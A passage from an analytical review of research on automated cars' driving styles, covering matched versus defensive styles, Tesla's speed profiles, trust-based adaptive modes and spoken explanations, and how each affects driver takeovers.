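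Trust ratings are also difficult to interpret. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers one question aloud eight times per drive: "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" A single item on a seven-point scale is quick to answer, and the repeated ratings showed trust dropping by about a third after a failure and then recovering, which a questionnaire at the end would have blurred. But a single rating is less precise and doesn't explain why the driver chose it. A driver who answers 4 might doubt that the car will brake for the truck, or might be sure that it will but doubt that it would warn her if its radar failed. Ayoub and colleagues instead used six items, with separate questions about risk, the car's judgement and whether it drove well enough for the person to do something else. That last question is the most useful of the six for a Level 2 car, because a driver who answers yes has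 misunderstood her job.

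## Setting how assertively the car drives

A manufacturer can make all its cars cautious, make them all assertive, or match each car's style to its driver. Matching is appealing because a car that brakes where its driver would gives the driver less reason to take over. Ma and Zhang tested this idea by varying both the car's style and the driver's, and found the fewest takeovers when the two matched. The case for matching is much weaker for aggressive drivers than for defensive ones, and an aggressive car is also harder to supervise.

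### Matched and mismatched drivers

Ma and Zhang screened 89 people with their driving questionnaire, excluded the 27 with moderate scores and recruited 32 of the rest, aged 18 to 39. The cut-offs differed by sex, so a score of 22 counted as aggressive for a woman but defensive for a man. Each participant rode in only one car. Eight aggressive and eight defensive drivers rode in the aggressive car, and the other 16 rode in the defensive one.

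The simulated route had eight routine scenarios, such as turning on a green light or stopping at a stop sign, and four hazardous ones. When a slow vehicle ahead braked, the aggressive car responded later than the defensive car, at the times-to-collision given earlier. When a vehicle cut in from the next lane, the aggressive car sped up and the defensive car slowed down. Both cars braked equally hard for a pedestrian who ran into the road. The researchers asked drivers to keep watching the road. Drivers could take control at any time by pressing a button.

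| Driver and car | Takeovers per drive | Trust (1 to 7) | Acceptance (−2 to 2) | Comfort (0 to 8) | Feeling of safety (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive driver, aggressive car | 2.00 | 5.88 | 1.17 | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| Aggressive driver, defensive car | 2.75 | 5.00 | 0.78 | 5.75 | 5.88 |
| Defensive driver, aggressive car | 3.00 | 4.75 | 0.57 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| Defensive driver, defensive car | 1.00 | 6.13 | 1.11 | 6.63 | 7.00 |

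Defensive drivers trusted the defensive car significantly more than the aggressive one and found it safer and more comfortable. For aggressive drivers, the differences between the two cars were smaller and not statistically significant, and they felt equally safe in both. Ma and Zhang suggest that aggressive drivers tolerate a wider range of driving styles, perhaps because they already have to hold back to obey traffic laws when they drive.

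Defensive drivers in the aggressive car said they took over because they felt unsafe or anxious, while aggressive drivers in the defensive car said they wanted to go faster or simply preferred to drive. The aggressive car's later braking at intersections may have worried the defensive drivers. To stop at the line from its average speed, braking steadily at its set rate, the aggressive car had to start braking about 124 metres away. The defensive car would have started at 179 metres. Defensive drivers took over from the aggressive car at 155 metres on average, before it was due to brake.

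Ma and Zhang also modelled how attitudes relate to takeovers, using drivers' ratings after each of the four blocks of the drive. Feeling safe predicted trust, trust predicted acceptance (coefficient 0.75), and acceptance predicted fewer takeovers (−0.23, on a log scale). One more point of acceptance went with about 21% fewer takeovers in that block. In this model, trust affects takeovers only through acceptance, which would fit the impatient driver behind the truck.

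However, drivers rated each block after driving it, when they had already taken over or left the automation on. Drivers who had taken over might have rated the car lower to justify doing so, which would produce much the same model results. The experiment did not vary trust or acceptance separately from driving style, so it cannot show that raising either would reduce takeovers.

### How solid the takeover result is

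The findings on takeover counts are less secure than those on trust scores. Ma and Zhang report a significant interaction between the driver's style and the car's (*t*(124) = 2.18). The 124 degrees of freedom equal 32 drivers times four blocks, minus four coefficients, so Ma and Zhang appear to have treated each driver's four blocks as independent, although they reflect the same person's tastes. A rough recalculation from the published means and standard errors, counting each driver once, gives an interaction of 2.75 takeovers with a standard error of 1.95. The p-value is then about 0.17, so the interaction could be due to chance.

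One of the follow-up comparisons also contains an error. The paper reports that aggressive drivers took over from the defensive car significantly more often than defensive drivers did (*t* = 0.94, *p* < 0.05), but a *t* of 0.94 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.35. The *t* value may be a misprint, but as printed it does not support the claim.

For matching the car's style to the driver's, the most important comparison is between aggressive drivers in the two cars. The eight in the defensive car made 22 takeovers, and the eight in the aggressive car made 16. But one driver in the defensive car made nine takeovers on straight road alone. The other seven averaged at most 1.9, slightly fewer than the average of 2 in the aggressive car, which was supposedly the better match.

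The procedure probably inflated this driver's count. To let everyone experience all the scenarios, the simulator switched the automation back on after 2,500 feet (762 metres) of manual driving, or 38 seconds at the speed limit. A driver who wanted to go faster for the whole trip therefore had to take over repeatedly. Even without this problem, eight drivers per group would be far too few for counts that vary so much, by the sample-size reasoning in the previous section.

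The experiment also provides little evidence about needed takeovers. The car could handle every scenario, so no takeover was needed to prevent a crash. A takeover could count as needed only if it stopped the car from breaking a rule. The aggressive car was speeding, so a driver who took over to slow down to the limit had a good reason. Matching would remove such takeovers by giving the speeding car to people who do not mind speeding.

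Some of the unneeded takeovers brought the car closer to a crash. In the slow-vehicle hazard, all six people who took over to slow down were in the aggressive car. The two aggressive drivers among them braked at only 1.1 m/s² on average, while the car would have braked at 6.1 m/s² on its own. They came within about 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, with a time-to-collision of 0.41 seconds. The four defensive drivers braked at 2.1 m/s² and kept about 7.5 metres away. Two aggressive drivers are too few to generalise from.

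### Accelerator or brake

In Ma and Zhang's results, the two mismatched groups took over at similar rates, 2.75 and 3.00 times per drive, although one group mostly found the car too slow and the other found it alarming. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Drivers’ Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles*, distinguished these complaints by recording whether participants pressed the accelerator or the brake to show dissatisfaction. The participants rode in a simulated automated car that drove aggressively, moderately or conservatively through four types of intersection, with and without stop signs and crossing traffic.

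Drivers pressed the accelerator more often and harder when the car drove conservatively, and the brake more often and harder when it drove aggressively. The researchers used a two-part model to estimate how often people pressed a pedal separately from how hard they pressed it. This suits pedal data because most of the time nobody presses anything, so a plain average would combine a few strong presses with many zeros. The more the car's style differed from the driver's own, the more the frequency of braking changed, but the difference had little effect on how hard people braked.

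Designers can use the direction of interventions to decide whether a car should drive more or less assertively. Suppose two versions of a car each draw 20 interventions per 100 km, but 17 are on the accelerator in one version and 17 are on the brake in the other. The first is probably too timid for its drivers and the second too bold, so they would need opposite changes. The total can also fall while drivers become more alarmed. For example, a bolder setting that removes ten accelerator presses but adds five alarmed brake presses cuts interventions from 20 to 15.

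The direction of a takeover also helps to separate needed takeovers from unneeded ones. Takeovers that prevent a crash usually involve braking or steering. Pressing the accelerator rarely prevents one, except when the car brakes for no reason with traffic close behind, so a design that reduces accelerator presses has probably removed few needed takeovers. If a design reduces brake presses, the team should check whether drivers still brake when the car fails.

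Lee, Liu and colleagues present pedal presses as a measure of trust that, unlike a questionnaire, shows exactly when the driver objects. This is convincing for the brake but less so for the accelerator, because a driver who fully trusts the car may still want it to go faster. Pressing a pedal to register an opinion is also easier than taking responsibility for the car, so the rates would not carry over directly to takeovers on the road.

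### Comfort, naturalness and the driver's own style

In most of the research, aggressive drivers don't rate aggressive cars highest, which suggests that people don't simply want a car that drives as they do. Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, showed 204 Chinese drivers videos of a careful and an aggressive car handling the same six events, such as following another vehicle or yielding to pedestrians. Both careful and aggressive drivers trusted the careful car more. Among people with high initial trust in automated cars, the study's model estimated careful drivers' trust at 6.0 out of 7 for the careful car and 4.0 for the aggressive one, and aggressive drivers' trust at about 6.0 and 4.6.

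Aggressive drivers minded the aggressive car less than careful drivers did, but they still trusted it less than the careful car. This explains how two studies can both find an interaction between the driver's style and the car's, yet point to different designs. In Ma and Zhang's data, each group did better with the car that matched its own style, whereas in Chen and colleagues' data, both groups did better with the careful car, and the difference was smaller for aggressive drivers.

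The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Chen and colleagues classed 133 of their 204 drivers as aggressive, and that group must include many whom Ma and Zhang would have called moderate and excluded. Chen and colleagues' participants also felt no acceleration, and they watched the two styles one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. However, their sample was much larger, and drivers in moving simulators have also preferred the careful car.

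In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) used such a simulator to distinguish comfort from naturalness, which they defined as closeness to the participant's own driving. The 24 participants rode along the same British roads in three automated cars. Two replayed recordings of human drivers, one who scored high on a questionnaire about sensation seeking (an appetite for intense or risky experiences) and one who scored low. A machine-learning model trained on human driving controlled the third.

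The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as great for the defensive recording as for the aggressive one. The odds of a higher naturalness rating were only about twice as great. The 11 participants who scored highest on sensation seeking found the two recordings about equally natural but still found the defensive one more comfortable. They recognised the aggressive driving as similar to their own but did not enjoy being driven that way. Each style came from one person's drive, so some of the difference could reflect those two drivers' quirks.

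The third car's speed rose and fell in much the same places as the defensive driver's, but with more frequent and sharper fluctuations. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about seven times as great for the defensive recording as for this car. Lowering the speed may therefore do little for comfort if the ride is still jerky.

Copying the driver exactly does not solve the problem either. Haselberger and colleagues secretly recorded how each participant steered along a simulated rural road, then replayed the recording as if an automated car were driving. The 32 people who completed the study rated their trust in a passive car at 3.95 out of 5, the replay of their own driving at 3.55 and a sporty car at 3.04. Comfort ratings fell in the same order. But people steer less steadily in a simulator, and the replay included their mistakes as well as their habits, which may be why they rated it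 lower than the passive car.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust the automated car themselves instead of using replays. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had driven manually, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left more room ahead. The controller may explain some of this, since software can hold a lane more steadily than a person at almost any setting, but it less easily explains the lower speeds and longer gaps.

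People may be poor judges of whether a car drives like they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 15 students drove a simulator and returned on another day to ride in four automated cars. One car drove defensively, one aggressively, one like another participant and one like the student, with the scenery changed to disguise it. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was their own, but that belief had little connection with how they had actually driven.

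This could reconcile some of the findings. Ma and Zhang classified drivers by what they said about themselves, so their matched cars may have suited how people thought they drove. But drivers don't always judge their own style this poorly. When Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, measured how 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove on a German motorway, the results agreed reasonably well with how calm or sporty the employees had said they were. Basu's students had to recognise their style as passengers, which is harder than describing it.

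### When style does not change trust

The motorway study is the best evidence from real traffic, and it found that matching the car's driving style to the person's own had no effect on trust. After driving themselves, the employees rode in the passenger seat of a car that kept to the speed limit, or to 130 km/h where there was no limit. A safety driver supervised the car, although the researchers presented it as a Level 3 system. Average trust rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after the ride. It did not differ significantly between people who drove similarly to the car and people who drove more aggressively, and the two groups felt equally safe.

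Comfort did differ, at 2.26 for the people whose style was similar to the car's and 1.83 for the more aggressive drivers, on a scale from −3 to 3. This difference may not support matching the car's style to the driver's, because more aggressive drivers might be harder to please in any car. Everyone rode in the same defensive car, and nobody rode in one more aggressive than themselves, so the study can't show whether the more aggressive drivers would have liked a more assertive car.

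Vasile and colleagues also asked participants to show, by driving, how they would want an automated car to behave. On average, they drove almost exactly as they had before. This contradicts Shah's finding that people choose a calmer style, unless people find it hard to act out a style that isn't their own. In that case, the demonstrations may reflect participants' habits more than their preferences.

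In *Driving Style*, Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) found no difference in trust between two ways of crossing a junction. One automated pod edged forward cautiously, as a person would to see around a corner, and the other crossed without hesitation, as if the road were already known to be clear. Peng and colleagues suggest that low speed may explain this result, because passengers have less to fear from a bold manoeuvre when the pod is slow.

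The effect of driving style probably depends on the traffic situation as well as on speed. In *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) took 18 people around a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back seat drove it defensively or aggressively. Median trust was 6 out of 7 for the defensive style and 5 for the aggressive one. The difference was significant in three of the seven traffic situations: stopping at a red light, stopping at a barrier and passing a cyclist. When the car met oncoming traffic on a straight road, participants hardly noticed the style. Caution can also make a car look less capable. One participant described the defensive car as "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid".

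The results are also mixed because studies use the same labels for different settings. Ekman and colleagues' aggressive car accelerated at between 1.1 and 2.3 m/s², while Ma and Zhang's defensive car accelerated at 1.7 m/s², the middle of that range. A team that took its "defensive" setting from one paper and its "aggressive" setting from the other could end up with two cars that accelerate at the same rate.

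### Whether an aggressive driver should get an aggressive car

The best argument for a bolder car is that a frustrated driver may take over and drive more dangerously than the car would. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, three aggressive drivers took over 16 times in total on straight road, and in 13 of those cases they then drove faster than the car had. On a real road, such a driver might also overtake in fog, as in the earlier example. A slightly faster car could reduce overall risk if it keeps him from taking over, even if he would rate a calmer car as more comfortable.

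But the defensive car was already driving at the speed limit. Like the Porsche commuters' car, it could have satisfied these drivers only by speeding, and it would have been speeding for the whole trip instead of only during a few manual stretches. Faster acceleration would not have helped much, because all but one of the 16 takeovers came after the car had reached its cruising speed. If a driver is impatient because he cannot see why the car is holding back, telling him the reason aloud may work better than driving faster.

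An aggressive style also leaves less time for needed takeovers. Suppose the car is closing on the truck at 11.1 metres per second, as before, but its radar has missed the truck. A driver who knows her car realises that something is wrong when it does not brake at its usual point. In the defensive car, that point is 4.5 seconds before impact. If she takes 1.5 seconds to respond, she has three seconds left and can avoid contact by braking at 1.9 m/s². In the aggressive car, it is 2.5 seconds before impact, so she has one second left and must brake at 5.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

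Matching the car's style to the driver's would give the aggressive car to the drivers least likely to make up for its late braking. When the aggressive car approached an intersection, aggressive drivers took over an average of 4.4 seconds before the stop line, and defensive drivers 6.8 seconds before it. The defensive drivers' early takeovers count as unneeded in the experiment because the car was going to brake. In a car that sometimes fails to brake, drivers with the same habit would catch failures with time to spare. Pairing a late-braking car with a late-braking driver would lower the takeover rate but leave less time to respond when something went wrong.

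Trust could make this worse. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, a 2023 study of responses to pedestrians and traffic, links higher trust to a preference for more aggressive driving and fewer attempts to take over. If so, drivers with high trust would welcome a bolder car but be slow to intervene in it, and a manufacturer that relied on their satisfaction would hear few complaints.

Matching the car's driving style to the driver's has a small benefit, even if Ma and Zhang's averages are accurate. With equal numbers of aggressive and defensive drivers, there would be 2.5 takeovers per drive if everyone had the aggressive car, 1.9 if everyone had the defensive car, and 1.5 if each driver had the matching car. Most of the improvement comes from not putting defensive drivers in aggressive cars. The further drop from 1.9 to 1.5 depends on a difference of six takeovers in total between aggressive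 drivers in defensive cars and those in aggressive cars, which one person's preference for speed could explain.

Ma and Zhang recommend matching the car's driving style to the driver's only within safe limits, by making small adjustments to individual settings. This is more defensible than making every setting aggressive for an aggressive driver, because some settings carry more risk than others. Pulling away briskly from a green light, or returning promptly to the set speed after a bend, can please an impatient driver without delaying the point at which the driver can tell that the car has missed an obstacle. Late braking and short following distances do delay it. A Level 2 car can therefore accelerate briskly but brake early and keep a longer following distance, whoever is driving.

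Such a car would also not need to sort drivers into types, which the questionnaires do inconsistently. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, go further and adjust the car's speed at particular places where the driver has corrected it. None of the experiments comparing drivers' own styles with the car's included a deliberate automation failure, so nobody knows whether the drivers who took over least would have braked in time.

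## Fixed, driver-selected and adaptive driving modes

After deciding how early its car brakes, a manufacturer can fix the rest of the driving style for every car, let the driver choose from a menu, or have the car adapt to the driver. An adaptive car could match the driver's preferences most closely, but it has to infer them, and a driver who has stopped watching the road can look much like one who is satisfied with the driving style.

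### One setting for everyone

A manufacturer choosing a fixed setting needs to know what most drivers will accept. In *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) asked people in a simulated Level 2 car, after each of a series of events in city traffic, how they wanted it to drive. Of 932 answers, 660 were "the same", 202 "more defensively" and 70 "more aggressively", so about three in four requests for a change were for more defensive driving.

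That favours a cautious default, but the participants were 23 years old on average, and in four of the six drives the car was already adapting to their answers, which probably raised the number who wanted no change.

A fixed setting poorly suits drivers whose preferences are far from the average. Someone who finds the car too slow in one bend will press the accelerator there every morning, because the car never adapts. But its usual braking point also stays the same from day to day, so a driver can learn it and notice when the car doesn't brake there.

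### A menu for the driver

Adaptive cruise control has long let drivers choose the following distance from a small menu. A menu needs no sensors or predictions, but drivers have to know what they want and what each option does. *Adaptive trust calibration* (2025), a Honda patent, lists two drawbacks, the extra work of choosing and the time people spend in driving styles they dislike before they settle on one. Zheng and colleagues add that preferences change with the situation, so a choice made on the motorway may be wrong in town.

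The names of driving modes can also mislead drivers. Students in Basu's study preferred the style they believed was their own, although they were poor at recognising it. A driver who thinks of himself as sporty may therefore choose the sporty mode and find that the car drives more boldly than he likes. He can switch back if he realises that the mode is the problem.

Switching modes also makes supervision harder. Suppose a driver switches to an early-braking profile after a month in a late-braking one, and that day the car fails to respond to a slower truck ahead. If she still expects the car to brake late, she loses the extra time to react that the early-braking profile should have given her. A menu whose modes all brake at the same point avoids this problem.

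### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's driver-selected modes are the best known. In 2022, drivers could choose a chill, average or assertive profile, according to Zheng and colleagues. Early versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature also let drivers set a maximum speed. Tesla removed that setting after releasing version 14 in 2025, and drivers now choose among five speed profiles that run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Each profile affects both the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report on owners' complaints about the change.

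Combining these settings may leave a driver who wants brisk lane changes at the legal speed without a suitable profile. Many owners told Tesla they would rather choose the driving style from the menu and set the speed themselves. Some say they often take over because the speed is wrong. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has called a driver-set maximum speed an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a popular solution that does more harm than good. As of August 2026, Tesla had no plans to restore it.

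The profiles also change with software updates, sometimes a lot. IT之家 reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the speed limit. These changes make the profiles hard for drivers to learn and for researchers to study, since "Standard" may refer to different driving behavior in data from different months.

The driver remains responsible for how the car drives in the selected profile, including any speeding fines. In KISM's local radio item *Mad Max Mode on a Tesla??* (2026), a woman stopped for speeding explained that her Tesla was in Mad Max mode.

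US regulators don't appear to have published a finding on the profiles. In October 2025, soon after Mad Max appeared, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was gathering information about the mode from Tesla. A year later, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the agency was reviewing a petition about speeding in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 of Tesla's robotaxis and does not concern the profiles that owners select.

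There seem to be no public data on takeovers by profile. Crash reports to NHTSA can show whether driver assistance was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Texas for which Tesla's report recorded driver assistance as engaged at 104 mph (167 km/h). But crash reports omit takeovers that ended without a crash, so nobody can calculate a takeover rate from them.

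Even complete data on takeovers by profile would be hard to interpret, because drivers choose the profile. If they select Mad Max mainly on empty motorways, it could have the lowest takeover rate of the five and still be the most alarming in traffic. A fair comparison would assign profiles at random, or compare them using the same driver, stretch of road and software version.

### Learning from the driver's corrections

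A car can also adjust itself by treating each takeover as a correction. In a 2026 experiment, Schwager and colleagues did this with a Level 1 feature that controlled only speed. When a driver pressed a pedal, the software changed the car's planned speed at that place for the next drive. To allow for late reactions, it extended the correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. To allow for overreactions, it averaged the driver's speed and the car's own, then smoothed the result.

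Averaging moves the car's speed toward the driver's preference in steps, which limits the effect of a single impatient drive. Suppose the car takes a bend at 60 km/h and the driver pushes it to 70. Ignoring the smoothing, the car will take the bend at 65 km/h on the next drive. If she pushes it to 70 again, it will take the bend at 67.5 km/h on the drive after that.

The 43 participants drove a 4.5 km simulated road repeatedly, first with the ordinary feature and then with the adaptive one. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time taken up by interventions fell from 54.7% to 23.0%.

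Part of that fall comes from how the researchers counted interventions. If a driver raised the set speed by 5 km/h in the ordinary car, the whole stretch at the higher speed counted as intervention. The adaptive car applied the same increase by itself on the next drive, and only new changes counted. This spares the driver some effort, but pedal use is easier to compare, and it fell less, from 22.3% to 12.0% of driving time. Everyone also drove the adaptive car last, so practice may have contributed.

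The software also learned from accidental inputs, and drivers found the results irritating to undo. Many also complained that the car's behavior was unexplained, for example when it showed a set speed of 70 km/h but drove at another speed because of something it had learned. For this reason, several drivers rated the ordinary car higher overall, even though they preferred how the adaptive car drove.

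A more serious problem is that a car learning from drivers' corrections can remove takeovers by speeding for them. The ordinary feature never exceeded the speed limit, but most of the speed changes the Porsche commuters made on straight roads were meant to exceed it.

Newer software can also take instructions in words. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a driving model that combines a driver's long-term preferences with short-term style instructions. Human evaluators judged that it followed the instructions better than two earlier systems did. They rated the car's path, so the result doesn't show whether a supervising driver would take over less often.

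### Following the driver's trust

Honda's US research institute and San José State University tested whether a car should adapt its driving style to the driver's trust. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, by Lee, Dong and colleagues, compared three simulated Level 2 cars in a study of 36 people. One car kept a fixed style, one used the style people said they preferred, and one adjusted its style as their trust changed. People preferred the trust-based car and took over least in it. The abstract gives no takeover counts or effect sizes, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

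Zheng and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same team, modes and number of people. Each participant rode in six automated drives of about ten minutes, with four events involving pedestrians and four involving traffic in each. The car had four styles:

| Setting | Highly defensive | Less defensive | Less aggressive | Highly aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 km/h | 43 km/h | 47 km/h | 50 km/h |
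| Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 1.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Pause at a stop sign | 3 s | 2 s | 2 s | 1.8 s |
| Shortest stopping distance | 40 m | 36 m | 17 m | 16 m |

The last row follows from the speed and braking settings, and the steps between modes are very uneven. Moving from "less defensive" to "less aggressive" more than halves the car's stopping distance, so it can brake much later. The steps on either side change the stopping distance little.

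After each event in the trust-based drives, participants rated the change in their trust on a scale from −2 (greatly decreased) to +2 (greatly increased). The software added up the ratings and made the car one level more aggressive when the total had risen by 2, or one level more defensive when it had fallen by 2. In the preference-based drives, a single request for a bolder or calmer car changed its driving style by one level. Adaptive drives started at one of the two middle levels, and fixed drives stayed at one of them.

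Participants took over more often from the preference-based car than from the trust-based car, even though the preference-based car drove the way they asked. One possible reason is that it changed its driving style too quickly. It changed after one answer, whereas a participant who felt slightly more trust had to say so twice before the trust-based car changed. The experiment therefore varied both the question participants answered and how quickly the car responded. Steadiness can't be the whole explanation, because participants also took over more often from the fixed car, which was the steadiest, than from the trust-based car.

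Another possible reason is that each answer was about the event that had just ended. Lee, Dong and colleagues found that people wanted the car to drive more boldly around pedestrians than in traffic. Someone who asked for bolder driving after an easy zebra crossing might next have met a left turn across oncoming cars, where she would have wanted more cautious driving. A rule that adapts more slowly follows these changes in preference less closely.

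Participants were instructed to press a pedal whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, and the car resumed control two seconds after they released it. Zheng and colleagues describe no planned failures of the automation, so fewer takeovers in this experiment means that drivers objected to the car's driving less often. It is unknown whether these drivers would have caught a failure.

Related studies support the link between trust and preferred driving style but don't establish which causes which. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) used statistical models to predict preferences and takeovers in a simulator. Trust was important for both, but preferences also varied with the traffic scenario, the car's current aggressiveness and whether the driver had braked, so a rule based on trust alone would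 miss these factors. Zheng's team took the settings for its four styles from *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022), which, according to Zheng and colleagues, found a strong correlation between trust in the car and preferred driving style. If trust makes people want a bolder car, and getting one raises their trust further, each adjustment could prompt another.

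### Guessing what the driver wants

A production car would have to infer a driver's preference, because drivers won't answer a questionnaire at every junction. Zheng and colleagues tried this with eye-tracking glasses, a pressure-sensing glove, a heart-rate and sweat sensor, and detectors that measured how close the driver's feet were to the pedals. Their model predicted the answers of people who were not in its training data with 76.0% accuracy, or 77.2% when it estimated trust first. That is only about five or six percentage points better than always guessing "the same", which would have been right about 71% of the time.

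The signals are more worrying than the accuracy. Participants looked more at the road and other cars when they wanted a more defensive car, and more at the sky and the car's interior when they wanted a more aggressive one. The researchers suggest that in the second case, participants may have been zoning out and wanted to get the trip over with. A car that learned this pattern would drive more aggressively when its driver was paying less attention.

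The Honda patent takes a simpler approach that also deals with the lag between events. Its software predicts the driver's next answer from the car's style, the type of event coming up and what she did in the last one (braked, accelerated or left the car alone). It then picks the style *s* that makes "drive the same" most likely:

*s*\* = the *s* that maximises *p*(same | *s*, next event, last takeover)

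The formula finds the driving style that the driver is least likely to object to, and a driver who is looking at her phone will object to very little. It does not compare the driver's trust with what the car can do, so despite the patent's title, it does not calibrate trust in Lee and See's sense.

### How the loop can reward overtrust

The trust-based rule creates a feedback loop in which a smooth event raises trust, higher trust makes the car drive more aggressively, and that driving changes both the risk and the next trust rating. Four answers of "slightly increased" are enough to move the car from "less defensive" to "highly aggressive". Those four events are weak evidence that the car is reliable, because a car that mishandled one such event in 50 would still get through four in a row 92% of the time.

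The loop can correct itself, because a driver frightened by more aggressive driving trusts the car less, and the car then drives more defensively. The patent suggests that the rule works best in this situation, since adjusting the driving style to trust reduced the mismatch with people's preferences when the car started out aggressive. When it started out defensive, the mismatch stayed the same and trust was lower.

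But this correction works only if the driver notices the added risk. Some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Number the four styles from 1 (most defensive) to 4. Suppose each smooth event adds 0.5 points of trust, and the car's boldness takes away 0.25 points per level, multiplied by the share of the risk that the driver notices. Trust stops rising when the two cancel out:

0.25 × level × share noticed = 0.5

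A driver who notices all the risk ends up with a car at aggressiveness level 2, while one who notices half of it ends up at level 4. The real relationship is surely less exact, but less attentive drivers would still get more aggressive cars whenever inattention hides risk. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* found that trust can also reduce attention, which would weaken the correction just as the car became harder to supervise.

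Takeovers also disturb the feedback loop, because a driver who takes over never sees what the car would have done and so bases her next trust rating on less evidence. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) models trust as a hidden state that depends on both how the car handles an incident and whether the driver takes over. It uses its estimate of trust to choose the car's route rather than its driving style. For a distrustful driver, an easier route has the advantage of not changing where the car starts to brake.

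### Limits on adaptation

The most useful limit is to let the adaptive mode change how briskly the car accelerates but not where it brakes or how closely it follows other vehicles. Even a driver who trusts the car too much would then have the same time to notice a truck that the automation has missed. Capping the speed at the legal limit would stop the car from learning to speed.

The car should also become more cautious faster than it becomes bolder. One alarmed press of the brake could make its style more cautious at once, while a bolder style would require consistent evidence over many drives. Schwager and colleagues similarly recommend sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those a driver repeats in the same place. This would keep an accidental press, or a takeover at a junction the feature cannot handle, from changing the car's style.

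The software should count the absence of a takeover as approval only if the driver was watching the road. If a camera shows that the driver was looking away, the software could discard that event or keep the current style until the driver looks back. The car should also announce changes of style, because drivers who don't know that it is driving more assertively can't adjust their supervision.

These limits are inferences from how the rules work, and the adaptive experiments did not test them. A direct test would let the car adapt to each driver for several weeks, then stage the same failures on a closed track in both the adapted and original styles. If drivers take over less often in the adapted style but catch as many failures with as much time to spare, the adaptation has removed only unnecessary takeovers.

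## Spoken explanations before the car acts

A car can also reduce takeovers by explaining its driving instead of changing it. Designers have to decide whether and when the car should speak, whether it should describe its action or give the reason, and whether it should wait for the driver to ask. Few experiments have counted takeovers with and without such speech. Most asked people how much they trusted the car, and their answers can miss a large change in what drivers do.

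### Whether to speak

The main evidence that explanations reduce takeovers is the fog experiment by Hock and colleagues. They randomly divided 38 people into three groups. One heard no explanations, another heard them from a synthetic voice, and the third heard the same voice while a virtual co-driver sat in the passenger seat. Each person spent four minutes in a simulated automated car, which caught up with a slower car after 37 seconds and stayed behind it at 60 km/h. Eight seconds after the car caught up, the voice first explained why it was staying behind. The voice spoke again at about 90 seconds, and each time the fog thinned, at 120, 160 and 200 seconds.

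The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Visibility at takeover | No speech | Voice | Voice and co-driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 500 m | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 800 m | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,100 m | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Never took over | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 12 |

While visibility was 200 metres, 92% of the drivers without speech took over, compared with 29% of those who heard the voice alone. The mean time to takeover was 68.8 seconds without speech and 154.8 seconds with the voice. Each message lasted only five to seven seconds, so drivers were not just waiting for the voice to finish.

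The second mean must include the four drivers who never took over, because the other ten cannot have averaged more than 148 seconds, given the visibility at which they took over. The researchers probably counted those four as taking over at 240 seconds, when the drive ended. If so, the voice may have delayed takeovers by more than the 86 seconds between the two means.

Trust was 5.23 out of 7 without speech and 5.31 with the voice. Acceptance was slightly lower with the voice, and neither difference was significant. A team that used only questionnaires would have concluded that the voice had no effect.

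One possible reason is that the voice gave drivers information about the road that they could use without thinking any better of the car. Or they may have followed the voice because it sounded official. A fourth group that heard only "The automation will not overtake", with no reason, would have helped separate these explanations.

Takeover times did not differ significantly between the co-driver and the voice alone. Eleven people called the co-driver uncanny and seven found it distracting, partly because the headset's narrow view made them turn their heads to see it.

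Later studies of voices have mostly measured trust. Avgousti's master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, compared spoken and written explanations among 36 people in a simulated car and counted how often they pressed a button to intervene. Speech raised trust more than text did, but the difference was not significant. People who were already more comfortable with automation intervened less often. According to UMSI's *Sound familiar?* (2025), a University of Michigan news article, people trusted an automated car more when its voice matched their gender. The voice's gender has no bearing on whether the car will brake, so it is a poor reason to take over less often.

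### When the advice outlasts the danger

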